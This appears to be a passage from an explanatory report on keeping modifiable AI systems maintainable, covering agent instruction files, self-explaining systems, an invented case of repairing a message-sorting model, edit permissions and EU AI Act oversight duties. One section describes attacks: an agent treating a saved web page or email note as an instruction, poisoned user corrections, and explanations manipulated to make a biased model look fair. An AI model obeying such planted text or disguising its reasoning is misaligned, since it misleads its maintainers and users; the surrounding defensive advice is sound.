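A language model can't easily fill these gaps, because it can write a section on every topic and still leave out a fact the maintainer needs. When the researchers gave one a checklist of topics, all 62 files it wrote had a section on ownership, although its prompt included no information about who owned the project. They also judged 278 sections from a version with access to examples from other projects, and found that only 19% preserved everything the developers' own sections required, while another 61% preserved part of it.

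Shanto and colleagues suggest reviewing an agent's instructions after it makes a mistake, after a related change to the project, and at regular intervals, but they have not tested this schedule. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study of how changes to instruction files relate to code quality, which could show whether careful maintenance helps.

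### What adaptive systems report about themselves

A system that changes itself could in principle explain to its maintainers what it did. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviews 105 studies of systems that explain their behaviour, in areas such as autonomous vehicles and smart homes. It counts a system as self-explaining only if the system can produce explanations while in use, and each explanation must give the important factors, at least one reason, and the steps that followed. Only 24 studies met this definition, and many of those described plans or early prototypes.

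The researchers rank such systems on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, a system recognises when its behaviour needs explaining and explains it without being asked. At Level 3, it can also adapt the explanation to end users, developers or other systems. No system they found had been built beyond Level 2, so a designer who wants one system to explain itself to all three groups had no finished example to copy. However, the search for studies ended in April 2025 and missed most recent language-model agents.

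Beyer and colleagues exclude plain logs because a list of events leaves people to work out the reasons for themselves. That makes sense for a ferry passenger, but a log is more useful to a maintainer than the scale suggests. The entry "Weight of 'hot' changed from 0.9 to 0 on 12 November" doesn't show why the weight changed, but ordinary code can record the change accurately every time. A generated explanation is an interpretation, and the review found no accepted standard for evaluating one. None of the self-explaining systems had been tested for robustness, such as whether a slight change in the input would produce a different explanation. A maintainer should therefore be able to open the log entries behind any explanation the system gives.

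### From a complaint to a closed record

In this invented example, a shop uses a learned model to sort customers' messages. The model adds up word weights to get the log-odds that a message is urgent, and sends the message to a phone team if the probability is at least 80%. In March, a customer complains that her message about an overheating charger went unanswered for four days.

The maintainer, who joined the company in January, opens the message and sees its score, the model version and the edits in force at the time. The score was 1.05, a probability of 74%. One edit, which had no end date, had set the weight of "hot" to zero. In the note beside it, a colleague who has since left wrote that customers were asking about "hot deals" during the November sales.

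She reruns the message with the old weight of 0.9. The score rises to 1.95, a probability of 88%, which would have sent the message to the phone team. She also checks for a fault that could have delayed the message and finds none.

The model has retrained several times since November. With "hot" held at zero, it learned to put more weight on "charger" and "burning", so restoring the old weight of 0.9 would count much of the same evidence twice. She therefore tests two repairs on 40 known safety complaints and a random sample of 560 ordinary messages. The shop receives 5,600 ordinary messages a week.

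| Version | Safety complaints sent to the phone team | Ordinary messages sent there | Ordinary messages sent there per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, with the edit | 31 of 40 | 14 of 560 | 140 |
| Current model, with the old weight restored | 38 of 40 | 49 of 560 | 490 |
| Model retrained without the edit | 37 of 40 | 17 of 560 | 170 |

The phone team can't handle 350 extra calls a week, so she chooses retraining. The new model is also trained on the November messages, and it now treats the word "deal" as evidence against urgency.

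Retraining has changed other weights, so she reruns the tests attached to the sorter's six other active edits. Only the edit meant to keep questions about warranty terms out of the urgent queue fails, so she reapplies it to the new model and repeats all the tests. The last row of the table gives the final results. She also checks that 80% is still a sensible threshold, since a cut-off chosen for one model may not suit the next.

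The access log shows that a staffing program reads the urgency scores to plan shifts, so the maintainer warns the program's owner to expect more calls. She then releases the new model to a tenth of messages for a week before extending it to all of them. The customer gets an apology and an explanation. After four weeks without a similar complaint, the maintainer closes the record.

| Field | Entry in this case |
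|---|---|
| Complaint | Overheating charger, four-day delay, with a link to the message |
| System at the time | Versions of the model, data and settings, and the edits in force |
| Cause and evidence | The November edit to "hot"; the message passes the threshold without it |
| Other explanations checked | A delivery fault, ruled out from the server log |
| Change | Edit to "hot" removed, model retrained, warranty edit reapplied |
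| Purpose | Send safety complaints to the phone team without flooding it |
| People | Who reported the problem, made the change and approved it |
| Tests | The cases used, and the results before and after |
| Dependent systems | The staffing program, and the date its owner was told |
| How to reverse it | Restore the previous model and its edits, then process later messages again |
| Review date | Before the next November sales |
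| Outcome | Results after four weeks, and the date of closure |

Several of these fields follow from published advice. Sculley and colleagues recommend storing each new configuration as a small change from the last one, showing the difference visually and having someone review it. Huang and colleagues imagine a tool for auditing hiring decisions. It would record the original concern, the changes tried and any alternative explanations. Recording the alternatives saves the next maintainer from repeating the search and gives her somewhere to start if the diagnosis is wrong.

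The record should link to the customer's message instead of copying it. Otherwise her personal details would stay in the maintenance files after the shop deleted them everywhere else.

### Who may change what

The colleague who edited "hot" probably had good reason to act quickly, but nobody else had to approve the change or give it an end date. Requiring approval for every edit would be slow, and users would resent having to ask before correcting their own profiles. It is more practical to set permissions by how many people a change affects and how much harm it could do. The rules below are based on design judgement.

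| What someone wants to change | Who may change it | Which change prevails |
|---|---|---|
| A user's preferences or facts about her | The user | Hers, over anything the system infers |
| Weights, thresholds or instructions that affect everyone | Developers and maintainers, with a second person's approval | The latest approved version |
| Limits on payments, deletions or other risky actions | A named owner, with a second person's approval | The limit, over any preference or instruction |
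| Notes the system writes for itself | The system, and people with access to them | A person's deliberate edit, over the system's own |

If a user tells an assistant to pay her bills without asking, but the company requires confirmation for payments above €100, the company's rule should prevail. The assistant should tell her this when she enters the preference rather than when a payment fails. The company's authority over payments does not justify overwriting unrelated preferences, such as her taste in films. When maintainers install a new model, they should carry over users' edits or tell users which ones they could not keep.

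Attackers can also exploit the parts of a system that are made modifiable. Someone could break into an account and alter a setting. An agent might save part of a web page or email as a note and later treat it as an instruction. If a system learns from everyone's corrections, a group could send misleading ones to change its behaviour for all users.

Explanations can also be manipulated. Biecek and Samek cite a survey of ways to make a biased model's reasoning look fair. A maintainer who suspects tampering should therefore compare the system's behaviour with that of an earlier saved copy, regardless of what its explanation display shows.

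A few simple defences can't guarantee safety, but together they make tampering easier to notice and reverse. The system can store the source of every entry and treat text from outside as information, never as an instruction. It can alert the owner when someone changes a shared setting, and keep the edit history where the people and programs making the edits can't rewrite it. An agent should not have permission to change its own limits. A recital to the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) likewise calls for built-in constraints, where appropriate, that the system cannot override.

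### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's oversight duties cover systems that it classes as high-risk. The shop's message sorter would probably fall outside them, but a program that screens job applicants would not. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, which is the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, including through suitable interface tools. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

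- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

The duties in Article 14 concern the system's output and operation, not what it has learned. A recruiter who can reject the program's ranking and press a stop button has much of what the article requires, even if nobody can correct the mistaken pattern behind the ranking. The program might then make the same mistake with the next applicant. Storing what the program has learned in a form people can modify would help prevent this, but Article 14 does not require it.

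The instructions for use come closer to what a maintainer needs. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires them to cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and maintenance, including software updates. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect and interpret the system's logs. They must list any changes to the system and its performance that the provider had planned when it first assessed the system's legal compliance. If the system keeps learning, a maintainer could use that list to see which changes to expect. The list won't include edits that people make later, so the organisation needs its own record of those.

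Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence what the system learns next. This could happen, for example, when a mail filter learns from its own sorting as if it were correct. Providers must also protect the system against unauthorised attempts to alter its behaviour.

The organisation that uses the system must also give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to *EU AI Act Human Oversight*. A recruiter who is allowed to override the program has little real authority to do so with only two minutes for each applicant and a manager who questions every disagreement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting a clear standard for "effective" oversight as an unsolved challenge.

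The EU has postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. The National Law Review's examples are employment, education and credit assessment for the first group, and medical devices and machinery for the second. Providers will also need a plan for monitoring their systems after release. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for that plan by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. A company that starts keeping maintenance records now will have some history to include in its plan.

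### What each group must be able to do

| Group | See | Change | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| End users | What the system has inferred about them, and what their edits changed | Their own preferences and facts about themselves | Any of their edits, without losing the others |
| Developers | Activations, weights, training data, and how each control did on the same tests | The model and its controls, in a copy that does not serve users | Any experiment, by returning to a saved copy |
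| Maintainers | Every active edit, with its author, reason, tests and dependent systems | Shared settings and edits in the running system, with approval | Any earlier change and what the system learned from it, or the whole release in an emergency |
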